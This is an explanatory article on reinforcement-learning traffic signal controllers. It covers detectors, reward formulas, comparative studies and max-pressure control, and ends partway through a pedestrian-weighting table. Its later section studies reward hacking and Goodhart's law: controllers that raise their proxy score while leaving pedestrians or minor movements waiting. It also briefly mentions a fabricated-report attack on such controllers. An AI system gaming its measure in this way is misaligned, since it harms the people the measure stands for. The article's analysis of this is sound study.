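# Reinforcement learning for traffic signal control: what the rewards measure, what they leave out, and how cities keep control

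## How traffic signals are controlled and where learning enters

Traffic signal control means deciding which road users may cross a junction, in what order and for how long. A controller in a roadside cabinet switches the lights, either on its own or on instructions from a central computer. Most controllers follow timings or rules that engineers wrote. Since about 2000, researchers have also tried reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns its own rule by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) describes the aim of both old and new methods as the safe and efficient movement of vehicles, and lists four usual measures of efficiency: travel time, queue length, number of stops, and throughput (the number of vehicles that get through in a given time).

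### What a controller decides

A movement is one stream of road users crossing the junction, such as northbound through traffic or pedestrians on one crossing. A stage is a set of movements that have green at the same time and whose paths do not conflict. Many papers call this a "phase", which means something else to British engineers. For a crossroads where right-turning traffic may go at any time, Wei and colleagues count eight movements that need a signal and eight ways to pair them without conflict.

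The controller picks the next stage and the length of its green. Between stages, a period of yellow and all-red called the intergreen lets the junction clear before new traffic enters. The survey gives its length as three to six seconds. In Great Britain, the yellow alone lasts a standard three seconds, according to the government's Traffic Advisory Leaflet 1/06. Every change of stage therefore means a few seconds when little traffic gets through the junction.

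That lost time explains much about cycle length, the time a signal takes to serve all its stages once. Suppose a junction has two stages, each change wastes five seconds, and a queue discharges one vehicle every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour. On a 40-second cycle, the junction loses a quarter of its time, and the busiest lanes in the two stages can pass a combined 1,350 vehicles an hour. On a 120-second cycle, the loss falls to a twelfth and the capacity rises to 1,650, but everyone faces a longer red. Once the cycle is longer than the minimum needed to serve the demand, the average delay per vehicle grows in proportion to the cycle length. The split is the share of green that each stage receives within the cycle.

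Where signals stand close together, the offset also matters. This is the time between the start of green at one junction and the start of green at the next. The simplest formula divides the distance between the junctions by the speed of traffic. For two junctions 400 metres apart on a road where traffic moves at 50 km/h, it gives about 29 seconds, so a group of cars released by the first signal reaches the second as it turns green. The two junctions must share a cycle length, or the offset will change from one cycle to the next. An offset that suits inbound traffic may stop outbound traffic, so two-way roads usually use a compromise between the two directions.

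### What the detectors can and cannot register

The most common detector is the inductive loop, a coil of wire under the road surface that responds to metal above it. It registers that a vehicle is present and for how long, and software uses this to calculate counts and gaps. The loop's position limits what else the software can infer. Hunt, Robertson and colleagues (1981) point out in *SCOOT*, the report that introduced the British control system of that name, that a loop just before the stop line cannot measure the length of a queue, because the first car to stop covers the loop and the cars behind it go uncounted. A loop at the far end of the street detects every arriving car, but the software can then only estimate the queue, because some of those cars park or turn off before they reach the signal.

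Cameras give a fuller picture, as they can show how many vehicles wait in each lane, where they are and how fast they move, although a lorry may hide the car behind it. A push button registers only that somebody has asked to cross. Later presses normally add nothing, so the controller receives the same request from one person as from a crowd of twenty, and none from a person who never finds the button. Some newer systems count pedestrians. According to the *SCOOT® Version History* from TRL Software, which now develops SCOOT, version 7 includes a walking period that depends on the number of pedestrians.

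### Four kinds of control

The time-of-day plan is the oldest kind of signal control still in wide use. It is a stored set of timings that runs at set hours whatever traffic is present. The US Federal Highway Administration notes that most such signals hold several plans, each with its own cycle length, splits and offsets. Engineers calculate the plans from average flows, which is cheap and predictable until the averages change. Hunt and colleagues complained that in many towns the underlying traffic counts were sparse and months or years old. A later British government leaflet, *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999), estimated that plans go out of date by about 3 percent a year.

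Actuated control adds local detectors and a few rules. The Federal Highway Administration defines it as control in which detector signals at least partly determine how much time each stage gets. A typical rule extends the green while vehicles keep crossing a loop detector, up to a maximum, and ends it after a gap of about three seconds if someone is waiting elsewhere. If nobody is waiting for a stage, the controller skips it. An engineer can read these rules and predict what the lights will do in any situation.

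Adaptive control recalculates the signal timings from live data, often for many junctions at once. Two systems dominate the literature, and neither uses RL.

SCOOT, which a British government laboratory began to develop in 1973, uses data from upstream detectors in a traffic model that predicts queues, delays and stops. Shortly before each stage change, it tests whether to switch earlier, later or on schedule, and moves the change by one to four seconds at most. Once per cycle, it also tests a four-second shift in each junction's offset. Every five minutes, or every two and a half when traffic is building up fast, it adjusts the cycle length of a whole area to keep the busiest junction at about 90 percent of capacity.

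The New South Wales government's Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System (SCATS) runs at more than 65,000 intersections, according to its *Who We Are* page. It measures the gaps between vehicles at the stop line to estimate how fully each approach uses its green time, then chooses the splits that best even out this "degree of saturation" between competing approaches. It also adjusts the cycle length to suit the busiest approaches and selects offsets from values preset by engineers. Barry McCann, an engineer at Dublin City Council, gives an example of a split decision in *A Review of SCATS Operation and Deployment in Dublin*. Stage A has 56 percent of the cycle and is 82 percent saturated, while stage B has 44 percent and is 70 percent saturated. SCATS moves three percentage points of the cycle from B to A because, of the seven options, this gives the most even predicted saturation, 78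 percent for A and 75 percent for B.

SCATS calibrates itself by updating some quantities from its own history, including the highest flow seen at each detector, but the procedure that turns measurements into timings stays as its engineers wrote it. The same is true of SCOOT, whose optimizer tests small timing changes in a model and keeps the good ones. Unlike RL, neither system revises how it chooses timings based on how its earlier choices turned out.

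### The reinforcement learning loop at one junction

Cities already hold years of signal records, but Wei and colleagues argue that existing signals follow preset plans, so the records contain too few examples of other timings and their effects. To learn what other timings would do, a program has to use trial and error, testing alternatives and observing the results, rather than only imitate the records.

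The formal description has five parts. At each decision the program, which the field calls an agent, receives a state *s*, a numerical description of the junction. It takes an action *a*, such as extending the present stage or starting another. Traffic then moves, and the junction passes to a new state *s′*. This is the transition, which depends partly on the action and partly on chance, since nobody knows exactly who will arrive next. The agent also receives a reward *r*, a number computed from measurements such as queues or delay. The last part is the discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count. The agent's goal is to maximize the expected value of the discounted return, the sum of all rewards from time *t* onward, each weighted by its distance in the future:

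Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + γ³ rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0, the agent would consider only the reward from the next few seconds. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten decisions away counts at 90 percent of its value, and one a hundred decisions away at 37 percent.

Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, trained an RL controller for one simulated crossroads. Its state is the number of vehicles in each lane, assumed to come from video or connected vehicles, and the green time elapsed for each current movement. It has eight actions, one for each compatible pair of movements. Its reward falls as total vehicle delay rises, and its discount factor is 0.99. The controller makes decisions only when the signal could lawfully change, and the program blocks any action that would end a green before its minimum time or skip a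 clearance interval.

Q-learning is the classic way to learn from such a loop. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of the return it will collect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and chooses the best-looking action from then on. After each decision it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right side". The reward *r* is what the agent has just received. The term max Q(*s′*, *a′*) is the highest estimate among all actions *a′* available in the new state *s′*, and γ discounts it because it lies one step ahead. The sum *r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*) is a new estimate that includes the reward the agent actually received. The bracket is the error, which is the difference between the new estimate and the old one. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the agent corrects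 in one update. A small value keeps one unusual minute of traffic from outweighing everything learned before. Unlike SCOOT, the update doesn't require a model of how traffic moves.

A table of Q-values soon becomes too large to be practical. The crossroads that Kwesiga and colleagues studied has ten approach lanes, and if each could hold anything from 0 to 20 vehicles, the lane counts alone would allow some 17 trillion states. Current systems therefore use a neural network, which can estimate values for states that did not occur in training. Many also replace Q-learning with related methods. Kwesiga and colleagues use proximal policy optimization, which adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly but evaluates each action with a very similar error term. They trained their system for 5,000 episodes of one simulated hour each, equivalent to about seven months of continuous traffic, though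 performance levelled off well before the end. No city would allow that much trial and error at a live junction, so training takes place almost entirely in simulators.

### One decision, from detector to lights

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a small Q-learning controller still in training decides every five seconds whether to extend the green on a main road or change to the side road. Its reward is minus the number of stationary vehicles at the end of each interval, its discount factor is 0.9 and its learning rate is 0.1.

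The cameras detect three cars approaching on the main road and eight standing on the side road. The controller's clock shows that the main road has had green for 20 seconds. These figures make up the state. The minimum green has passed, so the agent can either extend the green or change the signal. It estimates −60 for extending and −55 for changing. Both estimates are negative because every reward is a penalty. The agent changes the signal because −55 is the higher estimate. During training, it will sometimes deliberately choose the action with the lower estimate to find out whether that estimate is wrong.

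The lights go to yellow and then all-red for five seconds. The three main-road cars stop and one more joins the side road, so twelve vehicles are now standing and the reward is −12. Had the agent extended the green, only nine would be standing. Changing was therefore worse in the short run, but the side road is about to get its green, and the best estimate in the new state is −45. The new estimate for changing is −12 + 0.9 × (−45) = −52.5, which is 2.5 better than the old −55. The agent closes a tenth of that gap and stores −54.75. After many thousands of such corrections, the estimates start to reflect when a change saves more waiting than its intergreen adds. If the operator then freezes the estimates, the controller still reads the state and picks the action with the best estimate, but it no longer learns.

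### The number and the goal

This small controller's reward depends only on the number of stationary vehicles. A stopped bus with sixty passengers counts the same as a stopped car with one driver, and the count leaves out pedestrians waiting at the kerb.

The reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Traffic signal control used proxies before RL. SCOOT's performance index, for example, combines predicted vehicle delays and stops, and it leaves out much the same people as RL rewards do. RL gives the controller more freedom to optimize its proxy. SCOOT shifts a plan by a few seconds at a time, and an engineer can read the rules of actuated control, whereas a trained network may select any permitted stage at any permitted moment, with no written rules to explain the selection.

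Small signs of the gap appear even in a successful experiment. In simulation, the controllers of Kwesiga and colleagues cut average delay by 11 to 32 percent, depending on the movement, compared with well-tuned actuated control. The researchers also tested the more broadly trained of their two models on a very different traffic pattern. It still did better than actuated control for most movements, but vehicles in two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour waited slightly longer. The researchers explain that the reward counts total delay, so a movement with few vehicles may get less priority. The reward has no term for whether those drivers' wait is fair.

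A city wants safe crossings, fast ambulances, waits that people accept as fair and a tolerable volume of traffic. The controller optimizes a number that only partly reflects these goals. How much does that number leave out, who is worse off as a result, and what can signal operators do about it?

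## Delay, queues, speed, throughput and pressure as rewards

Most papers on learned traffic signals state one aim, to shorten vehicles' average travel time, but they rarely use travel time as the reward. Wei and colleagues explain why. A vehicle's travel time can't be measured until its trip ends, and by then several junctions may each have made many decisions, so the figure doesn't show which of them helped. Travel time also depends on things the signal can't control, such as how fast a driver goes on an empty road, and the controller seldom has information about where a vehicle is heading. An RL agent needs a number it can compute within seconds of each decision. Seven such numbers recur in the literature, all proxies for travel time, which is itself a proxy for what a city wants from its streets.

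### The seven formulas

*Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020) gives six of these rewards in a common notation. The formulas below simplify that notation. The sums run over all lanes or vehicles approaching the junction.

The queue-length reward is minus the number of vehicles standing on the approaches:

r = −Σ q

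Here q is the queue in one lane. Some papers count a vehicle as standing when its speed is below 0.1 metres per second, and others only when it has not moved at all. One variant squares the total, so an eleventh queued car adds 21 to the penalty while a third adds 5.

The waiting-time reward adds up seconds instead of vehicles:

r = −Σ w

Here w is the time a vehicle has spent standing since the previous decision. Measuring it requires equipment that can track individual vehicles. Other papers count it from when the vehicle enters the road network, or reset it to zero whenever the vehicle moves, even if it only creeps forward two metres.

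Lost time also covers vehicles that move slowly:

r = −Σ Σ δ (1 − s / s_max)

The second sum runs over the short time steps since the previous decision, each δ seconds long. The vehicle's speed is s, and the highest speed allowed is s_max. A car that travels at 25 km/h for ten seconds on a 50 km/h road loses five seconds, and this lost time is vehicle delay, measured as it builds up.

The change-in-delay reward compares two successive intervals between decisions:

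r = D(previous interval) − D(latest interval)

D is the total delay in an interval, so the reward is positive when delay is falling and negative when it is rising.

Average speed is the one reward in this group that depends on a mean and not a total:

r = (1 / n) Σ s / s_max

Here n is the number of vehicles on the approaches, and the result ranges from 0 (all vehicles stopped) to 1 (all moving at the speed limit). A variant multiplies this result by an estimate of current demand, so the same speed gives a higher reward in heavy traffic.

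The throughput reward is simply the number of vehicles that have crossed the junction since the previous decision.

Pressure compares the queues on either side of the junction:

r = −Σ |x_in − x_out|

Wei and colleagues describe a version of pressure that adds up, over every movement, the imbalance between the number of vehicles upstream (x_in) and the number downstream (x_out). *Expression might be enough* (2021) uses the absolute pressure of the junction as a whole.

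The change-in-delay reward looks like a different goal from plain delay, but a little algebra shows that it is almost the same one. If D₀ is the delay in the interval just finished, the discounted sum of all later changes is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can no longer affect D₀, and the second bracket is the ordinary discounted delay. Over a long run, the two rewards therefore rank any two ways of operating the signal in the same order. They are not equally easy to learn from, though, because the gap between a good choice and a bad one shrinks by the factor 1 − γ while the random variation in arrivals does not.

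### When a shorter queue means a shorter trip

In *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019) objected that researchers were choosing rewards ad hoc, without proof that increasing the reward would shorten journeys. They gave such a proof for a reward based on queue length.

The argument rests on counting the same thing in two ways. Take N vehicles, and a period of τ seconds that begins when the first arrives and ends when the last has crossed. In each second, every standing vehicle produces one vehicle-second of waiting. Counted second by second, the total is the sum of the queues, which equals τ times the average queue q̄. Counted vehicle by vehicle, it is the sum of everyone's waiting time. The average wait is therefore τq̄ / N. If the approach is l metres long and an unhindered vehicle travels at μ metres per second, the average travel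 time is

T = τq̄ / N + l / μ

The last term is a constant, so an agent that minimizes the sum of the queues also minimizes average travel time. If the queue averages ten vehicles over 600 seconds and 300 vehicles are served, the average wait is 20 seconds.

The equivalence holds only under several conditions. The discount factor must be 1, or later seconds of waiting will count for less than earlier ones. The agent must count the queue at equal intervals, which it may not do if its decisions vary in length. Every vehicle must be either standing or travelling at full speed, but many crawl in heavy traffic. The set of vehicles must be fixed, so drivers cannot change route in response to the signal. Even then, the result concerns only an average, which is the same whether ten drivers wait six seconds each or one of them waits a minute and the rest do not wait.

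In a simulation with uniform traffic, Zheng and colleagues found an average travel time of 31.7 seconds with queue length as the reward and 105.6 seconds with delay. None of the combinations they tried did better than queue length alone. They treat delay and waiting as the same quantity in their derivation, so the size of the gap probably reflects how well the agent learned rather than a conflict between reducing queues and reducing delay.

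### Three cars on a side road

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of reward can matter. One vehicle arrives on a two-lane main road every two seconds. A queue there is discharging at the full rate of one vehicle a second. Three cars are waiting on a side road, whose single lane can release one every two seconds. Each change of stage loses four seconds, and the controller makes a decision every ten seconds.

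Suppose the reward is throughput and the discount factor is 0, so that only the next ten seconds count. Extending the main-road green lets ten vehicles through. Switching loses four seconds and leaves six, enough for the three side-road cars, so the controller extends the green. Once the main road's queue has gone, an extension still lets through the five vehicles that arrive in ten seconds, so the controller never switches. It wouldn't switch even with thirty cars on the side road, because only three can leave in six seconds.

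Now suppose the agent counts the queue every second, with a discount factor close to 1. Serving the side road and returning stops the main road for 14 seconds (four, six and four). If the main road has no queue to begin with, seven vehicles collect there and take another 14 seconds to clear, for 98 vehicle-seconds of waiting. The side-road cars add 24 while they wait, which brings the total to 122. Holding the main-road green adds three vehicle-seconds of waiting every second. After 41 seconds it has caused more waiting than the change would have, and the total keeps rising while the side-road cars wait.

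A signal change causes 28 more vehicle-seconds of delay for each vehicle still queued on the main road, so the agent does best to let that queue clear before switching.

The queue reward works here only because the agent looks ahead. Over a single ten-second interval with no main-road queue, holding the green leaves three cars standing and changing leaves five, so an agent that considered only the next interval would hold the green forever under either reward. Similarly, in simulations using traffic data from a Chinese city, Zheng and colleagues found that their queue-based controller performed much worse when they set its discount factor to 0. Looking ahead helps less with a throughput reward, which counts each car once, whenever it leaves. An agent with a discount factor near 1 therefore gains almost as much by releasing the three cars ten minutes later as by releasing them now.

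When a junction has capacity to spare, two controllers can have nearly the same throughput but very different delays. In *Using a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent for Traffic Signal Control*, Genders and Razavi (2016) trained a large neural network and a small one, using the change in cumulative delay as the reward. The two let through 2,456 and 2,452 vehicles in 75 simulated minutes, but cumulative delay averaged 719 seconds with the large network and 4,085 with the small one.

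### The Manchester comparison of 2020

For years, researchers could not tell which reward worked best, because each paper used its own junction, traffic and measure of success. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues held all three constant. They used SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, to model a real four-arm junction in Greater Manchester, and calibrated the model with three and a half months of camera data. Their agents were deep Q-networks (DQN), the neural-network form of Q-learning. Each agent chose between a main-road stage and a side-road stage, and an emulated controller enforced the minimum greens and intergreens.

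The researchers trained ten agents for each reward and kept the best one. They tested it in 100 half-hour simulations at each of three demand levels (1,714, 2,117 and 2,400 vehicles an hour). The middle level was close to both the junction's observed peak and its capacity. For comparison, they ran two controllers that do not learn: a standard British form of actuated control and a fixed rule that always serves the longest queue. The table gives the average time a vehicle spent standing, in seconds.

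| Reward or rule | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, adjusted for demand | 6.1 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Average speed | 6.2 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Queue length, squared | 6.4 | 8.6 | 16.2 |
| Queue length | 6.6 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Lost time | 6.8 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| Waiting time | 6.6 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
| Change in lost time | 8.3 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| Change in waiting time | 7.2 | 16.6 | 29.2 |
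| Throughput | 28.0 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
| Longest queue first (no learning) | 6.3 | 9.5 | 21.3 |
| Actuated control (no learning) | 8.7 | 14.8 | 27.9 |

The gaps between the best rewards are small. At medium demand, demand-adjusted speed beat queue length by 0.8 seconds, while the reported spread of each result was more than a second. The table also doesn't show how often training went badly, because each row gives only the best of ten agents. Throughput did so much worse than everything else that these doubts don't matter for it. At medium demand, vehicles stood still more than three times as long under the throughput agent as under ordinary actuated control.

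Cabrejas Egea and colleagues do not explain why the throughput reward failed, and the cause may not be the one in the side-road example. In their set-up, the agent made its next decision 0.6 seconds after extending a green, but after a change it had to wait for the intergreen and a minimum green. A single reward could therefore count more vehicles after a change than after an extension. That would encourage the agent to switch too often, which also wastes green time.

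The waiting-time row is odder. At medium demand, the waiting-time reward ranked sixth of the nine rewards at reducing waiting time. The researchers suggest that queues and speeds describe a single moment, which suits the mathematics of RL, whereas accumulated waiting time depends on earlier moments. The agent's state covered only the last 12 seconds, so it could not always tell how long a vehicle had been waiting. They also note that a speed reward penalizes slow-moving traffic, which a count of stopped vehicles misses.

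Rewards based on the change in delay were among the worst in this comparison, which was surprising at the time because seven earlier papers had used them. The algebra above suggests that they did poorly because they were hard to learn from. Consistent with that, the change in queue length, which is easier to measure at a single moment, did as well as queue length itself at medium demand, with an average wait of 9.0 seconds.

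The high-demand column also needs caution because the average wait depends partly on when the researchers stop the simulation. When more vehicles arrive than a controller can serve, the queue grows for as long as the simulation runs. Song, Eder and colleagues (2026) argue in *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* that travel times are comparable only at levels of demand that every controller in the comparison can handle. The Manchester team chose 2,400 vehicles an hour because it was slightly more than the junction could serve.

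The experiment left out the junction's pedestrian stage, so its ranking applies only to vehicles. The ranking also covers only one junction and one type of agent, and it is now six years old. A later experiment in Manchester included pedestrians.

### What max-pressure control guarantees

Cabrejas Egea and colleagues did not test pressure because it requires data from the streets beyond the junction. Pressure appeals to researchers because of max-pressure control, a method that picks the stage with a fixed formula and does no learning. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces max-pressure control to a 1992 method for routing data through radio networks, which two groups independently adapted to traffic signals in 2012 and 2013.

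At each decision, the controller gives every movement a weight. For traffic going from street *l* to street *m*, the weight is

w(l, m) = x(l, m) − Σ r(m, p) x(m, p)

The first term is the number of vehicles waiting to make that movement. The sum covers the queues they would meet at the far end of street *m*, each multiplied by r(m, p), the share of traffic on *m* that continues to street *p*. The controller multiplies each movement's weight by the rate at which the movement can discharge, then adds up the results for each stage. It gives green to the stage with the highest total.

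Suppose, again with invented numbers, that twelve cars are waiting to go north. On the street they would enter, 60 percent of traffic goes straight and 40 percent turns. Eight cars are waiting there to go straight and five to turn. The downstream term is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8, so the northbound movement has a weight of 12 − 6.8 = 5.2. Seven cars are waiting to go east into an empty street, so the eastbound movement has a weight of 7. If both movements discharge at the same rate, the eastbound cars get green despite their shorter queue, because the northbound cars would only join another queue.

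Max-pressure control guarantees maximum stability, which means that for any feasible demand it keeps the long-run average of the total queue across the network below some finite limit. Demand is feasible if some mix of stages would give every movement more capacity than its average flow requires. Max-pressure control works without a forecast or knowledge of the level of demand, and each junction needs to measure only its own queues and those on the next streets. No controller can keep queues bounded when demand exceeds the network's capacity.

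The proof tracks the sum of the squares of all the queues. Squaring gives long queues more weight. Under max-pressure control, the expected change in this sum from one step to the next is at most k − εX, where X is the total queue and k and ε are positive constants. When X is large, this bound is negative, so the sum tends to fall. The long-run average of X therefore cannot exceed k / ε.

That limit may be very high. The theorem does not guarantee the shortest possible delay or limit how long any one driver waits. It also holds only in a simplified model of traffic. Al Asif and colleagues list the assumptions: a vehicle that leaves one queue joins the next at once, streets can hold any number of vehicles, each turning movement has its own queue, and the proportion of drivers making each turn never changes. Real streets fill up and block the junction behind them, and many lanes serve two movements.

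The original method also ignored the time lost at each change of stage. Su and Deng (2026), in *LightSim*, a fast traffic simulator, show how much this can increase delay at a single junction. With a minimum green of five seconds, max-pressure control kept average delay at 1.1 seconds. They then made arrivals random and added two seconds for drivers to get moving after each change. Including yellow and all-red, each change now took seven seconds, for as little as five seconds of green, and average delay rose to 40.7 seconds. Raising the minimum green to 15 seconds reduced it to 0.5 seconds. Al Asif and colleagues describe versions that keep the current stage until another has clearly higher pressure, and researchers have proved that the guarantee still holds for some of these despite the lost time.

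Song and colleagues' results also show that the theorem applies to a model. They simulated a corridor of three junctions where vehicles take time to travel and each signal change takes two seconds. Their RL controllers, trained at only one level of demand with minus the queue length as the reward, stayed stable over a substantially wider range of demand than max-pressure control. No controller could have had a wider range than max-pressure control if the theorem's assumptions had held on that corridor.

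The stability guarantee for max-pressure control does not extend to an RL agent with a pressure reward. The proof requires the controller to choose the stage with the highest pressure at each decision, and an agent that learns to keep the remaining pressure low may choose another. Al Asif and colleagues distinguish such agents from hybrid controllers that keep the max-pressure rule and use RL only to adjust parts of it, such as how readily it switches. Some of the hybrids retain a proof of stability.

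Pressure may still be a good reward in practice. Su and Deng trained DQN agents on four rewards at one simulated junction and scored them by the queues that built up. The pressure agent did best, followed by the agents trained on queue length and delay, which tied. The throughput agent came last, with about two and a half times the pressure agent's accumulated queue, although the numbers of vehicles served differed by only five in nearly 18,000. As in Manchester, the reward that matched the scoring measure did not produce the best score. Su and Deng report one figure per reward and no measure of variation, so the order of the top agents could change if the experiment were repeated.

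### Rewards in recent papers

Speed did not become the standard reward after the Manchester result. Song and colleagues use queue length, and the 2026 crossroads study by Kwesiga and colleagues uses total vehicle delay. *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026) proposes a new reward and compares it with three familiar ones: waiting time, queue length and the change in waiting time.

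Some recent work tries to account for traffic that has not yet reached the junction. *FutureLight* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a junction where two vehicles wait on the north–south road and one on the east–west road. A controller that relies on current pressure gives green to the north–south road, even if four more vehicles are about to arrive on the east–west road. The paper's RL controller predicts such arrivals from planned routes, like those that navigation services hold, and its reward includes the congestion expected in the near future.

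Many papers use a weighted sum of several measures as the reward. The controller in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) has both waiting time and queue length in its reward, and the experiments include versions retrained without some of these terms. Wei and colleagues warned in 2019 that a higher total does not guarantee a shorter travel time, that small changes in the weights can produce very different controllers, and that there is no principled way to choose the weights.

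*Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026) shows how many choices one line can contain. Its reward is

r = −0.7 × waiting + 0.2 × speed − 0.1 × fuel

Each term is a fraction of a typical maximum, capped at 1. The text sets the maximum for fuel at 50 millilitres, but the formula divides by 100, which halves fuel's weight in the reward. The waiting-time term reaches its cap at 200 seconds, so it stops responding to longer waits when congestion is at its worst.

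Almost all of these rewards measure vehicles. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) reviews the rewards in 44 studies and finds that queue length combined with waiting time is the second most common design, used in five. Only two of the 44 also accounted for other ways of travelling, such as walking.

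## How a controller can score well and fail the people it serves

A proxy gap is the difference between what a controller's reward measures and what a city wants from the junction. The reward may leave out something the city cares about, such as pedestrians, or give it the wrong weight. The sensors may measure it badly. People may also change their behavior in response to the controller, so that the reward no longer tracks what engineers chose it to track.

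### One crossing and four gaps

A small model with invented numbers shows how each gap works. Suppose a pedestrian stage stops all vehicles and causes C vehicle-seconds of delay each time it runs. Pedestrians arrive at a rate of λ (lambda) per second, and the controller runs the stage every T seconds, so people wait T/2 seconds on average. The reward gives a weight of *a* to each vehicle-second of delay and *b* to each pedestrian-second of waiting. The average penalty per second is then

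aC / T + bλT / 2

Running the stage less often shrinks the vehicle term and enlarges the pedestrian term. The total is lowest when

T = √(2aC / bλ)

If each pedestrian stage adds 100 vehicle-seconds of delay, one pedestrian arrives per minute and both weights are 1, the best interval between pedestrian stages is 110 seconds, and pedestrians wait 55 seconds on average.

If the city values a pedestrian's time as much as a driver's but an engineer sets *b* to 0.1, the interval rises to 346 seconds and the average wait to 173 seconds. The wait grows only with the square root of the error, so a slightly wrong weight does little harm. Leaving pedestrians out altogether sets *b* to zero. The best interval is then infinite, so the controller never runs the stage.

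A camera that misses nine in ten pedestrians also produces a 346-second interval. The weights are correct in this case, so an engineer who reviewed the reward would find nothing wrong.

Changes in people's behavior are harder to detect. Suppose half the pedestrians tire of waiting and cross on red or walk elsewhere. The arrival rate halves, the best interval for everyone else rises from 110 to 155 seconds, and the penalty falls by 29 percent. The controller appears to have improved because some of the people it served badly have disappeared from its data. Drivers also respond, by changing route or making extra trips. Somebody may also feed the controller false data. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) examines fabricated vehicle reports that change which stage an RL controller selects.

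### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The general idea is older than RL. In a 1975 remark about monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation that Marilyn Strathern later popularized: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

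*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimizing a measure can fail to achieve the goal behind it. In the regressional form, choosing whatever scores best on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors. For example, a controller trained on faulty camera counts may partly learn to produce the conditions in which the camera undercounts. In the extremal form, optimization pushes the system into unusual conditions where the measure no longer tracks the goal. In the causal form, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal, and in the adversarial form, other people break it in pursuing their own aims.

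The four gaps describe where a problem with the reward comes from, and these mechanisms explain how it causes harm. Omissions and wrong weights often cause harm through the extremal mechanism. Under ordinary timings pedestrians get a turn anyway, so a junction with short vehicle queues may well have tolerable waits for pedestrians too. A controller that optimizes queues hard enough can keep them short while making pedestrians wait too long. People's response fits the causal and adversarial mechanisms.

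Over-optimizing a measure is not always harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization does not advance the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal occur. This matters for signals because there is no natural limit on how long a controller can keep someone waiting.

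In RL, the usual term for the problem is reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it its first formal definition. Let π and π′ be two policies, meaning two complete ways of choosing actions. Let J₁ be the expected return under the proxy and J₂ the expected return under the true reward. The proxy is hackable if some pair of policies satisfies

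J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can improve the score while worsening the real outcome. One example is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen but is still safe, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

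Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may choose any policy, including randomized ones, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. By this strict definition, practically every reward in the traffic literature is hackable.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a more practical test for reward hacking. They start from a base policy, such as the way people drive today. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. For a traffic signal, the obvious base policy is the city's existing controller.

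### Thirty rewards for one junction

In *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*, Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020) restored the pedestrian stage that the first Manchester study had left out. The agent could choose a north–south stage, an east–west stage, or a stage that gives green to all four crossings and red to all vehicles. It could extend a stage any number of times. Its state now included a yes-or-no signal for the push button.

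All the rewards had the same structure:

R = a × (vehicle reward) + b × (pedestrian reward), with a + b = 1

The researchers tested 30 versions of the reward, based on queues, waiting time, delay, speed and throughput. For the waiting-time, delay and throughput rewards, they tried weighting vehicles and pedestrians equally, then 0.2 for vehicles and 0.8 for pedestrians, and then 0.05 for vehicles and 0.95 for pedestrians. They trained and tested the agents as in the first study, so each result again comes from the best of ten agents. The table gives average waits in seconds for some of the rewards, in normal traffic and at the junction's peak (the first study's low and medium demand).

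| Reward or rule | Weights (a, b) | Vehicles, normal | Pedestrians, normal | Vehicles, peak | Pedestrians, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | equal | 6.4 | 850 | 8.6 | 850 |
| Delay | 0.2, 0.8 | 8.4 | 47 | 11.5 | 79 |
| Delay | 0.05, 0.95 | 7.9 | 26 | 11.4 | 30 |
| Waiting time | equal | 7.8 | 41 | 14.7 | 110 |
| Waiting time | 0.05, 0.95 | 8.3 | 19 | 16.5 | 19 |
| Throughput | equal | 18.7 | 24 | 35.3 | 26 |
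| Throughput | 0.05, 0.95 | 26.3 | 101 | 56.4 | 131 |
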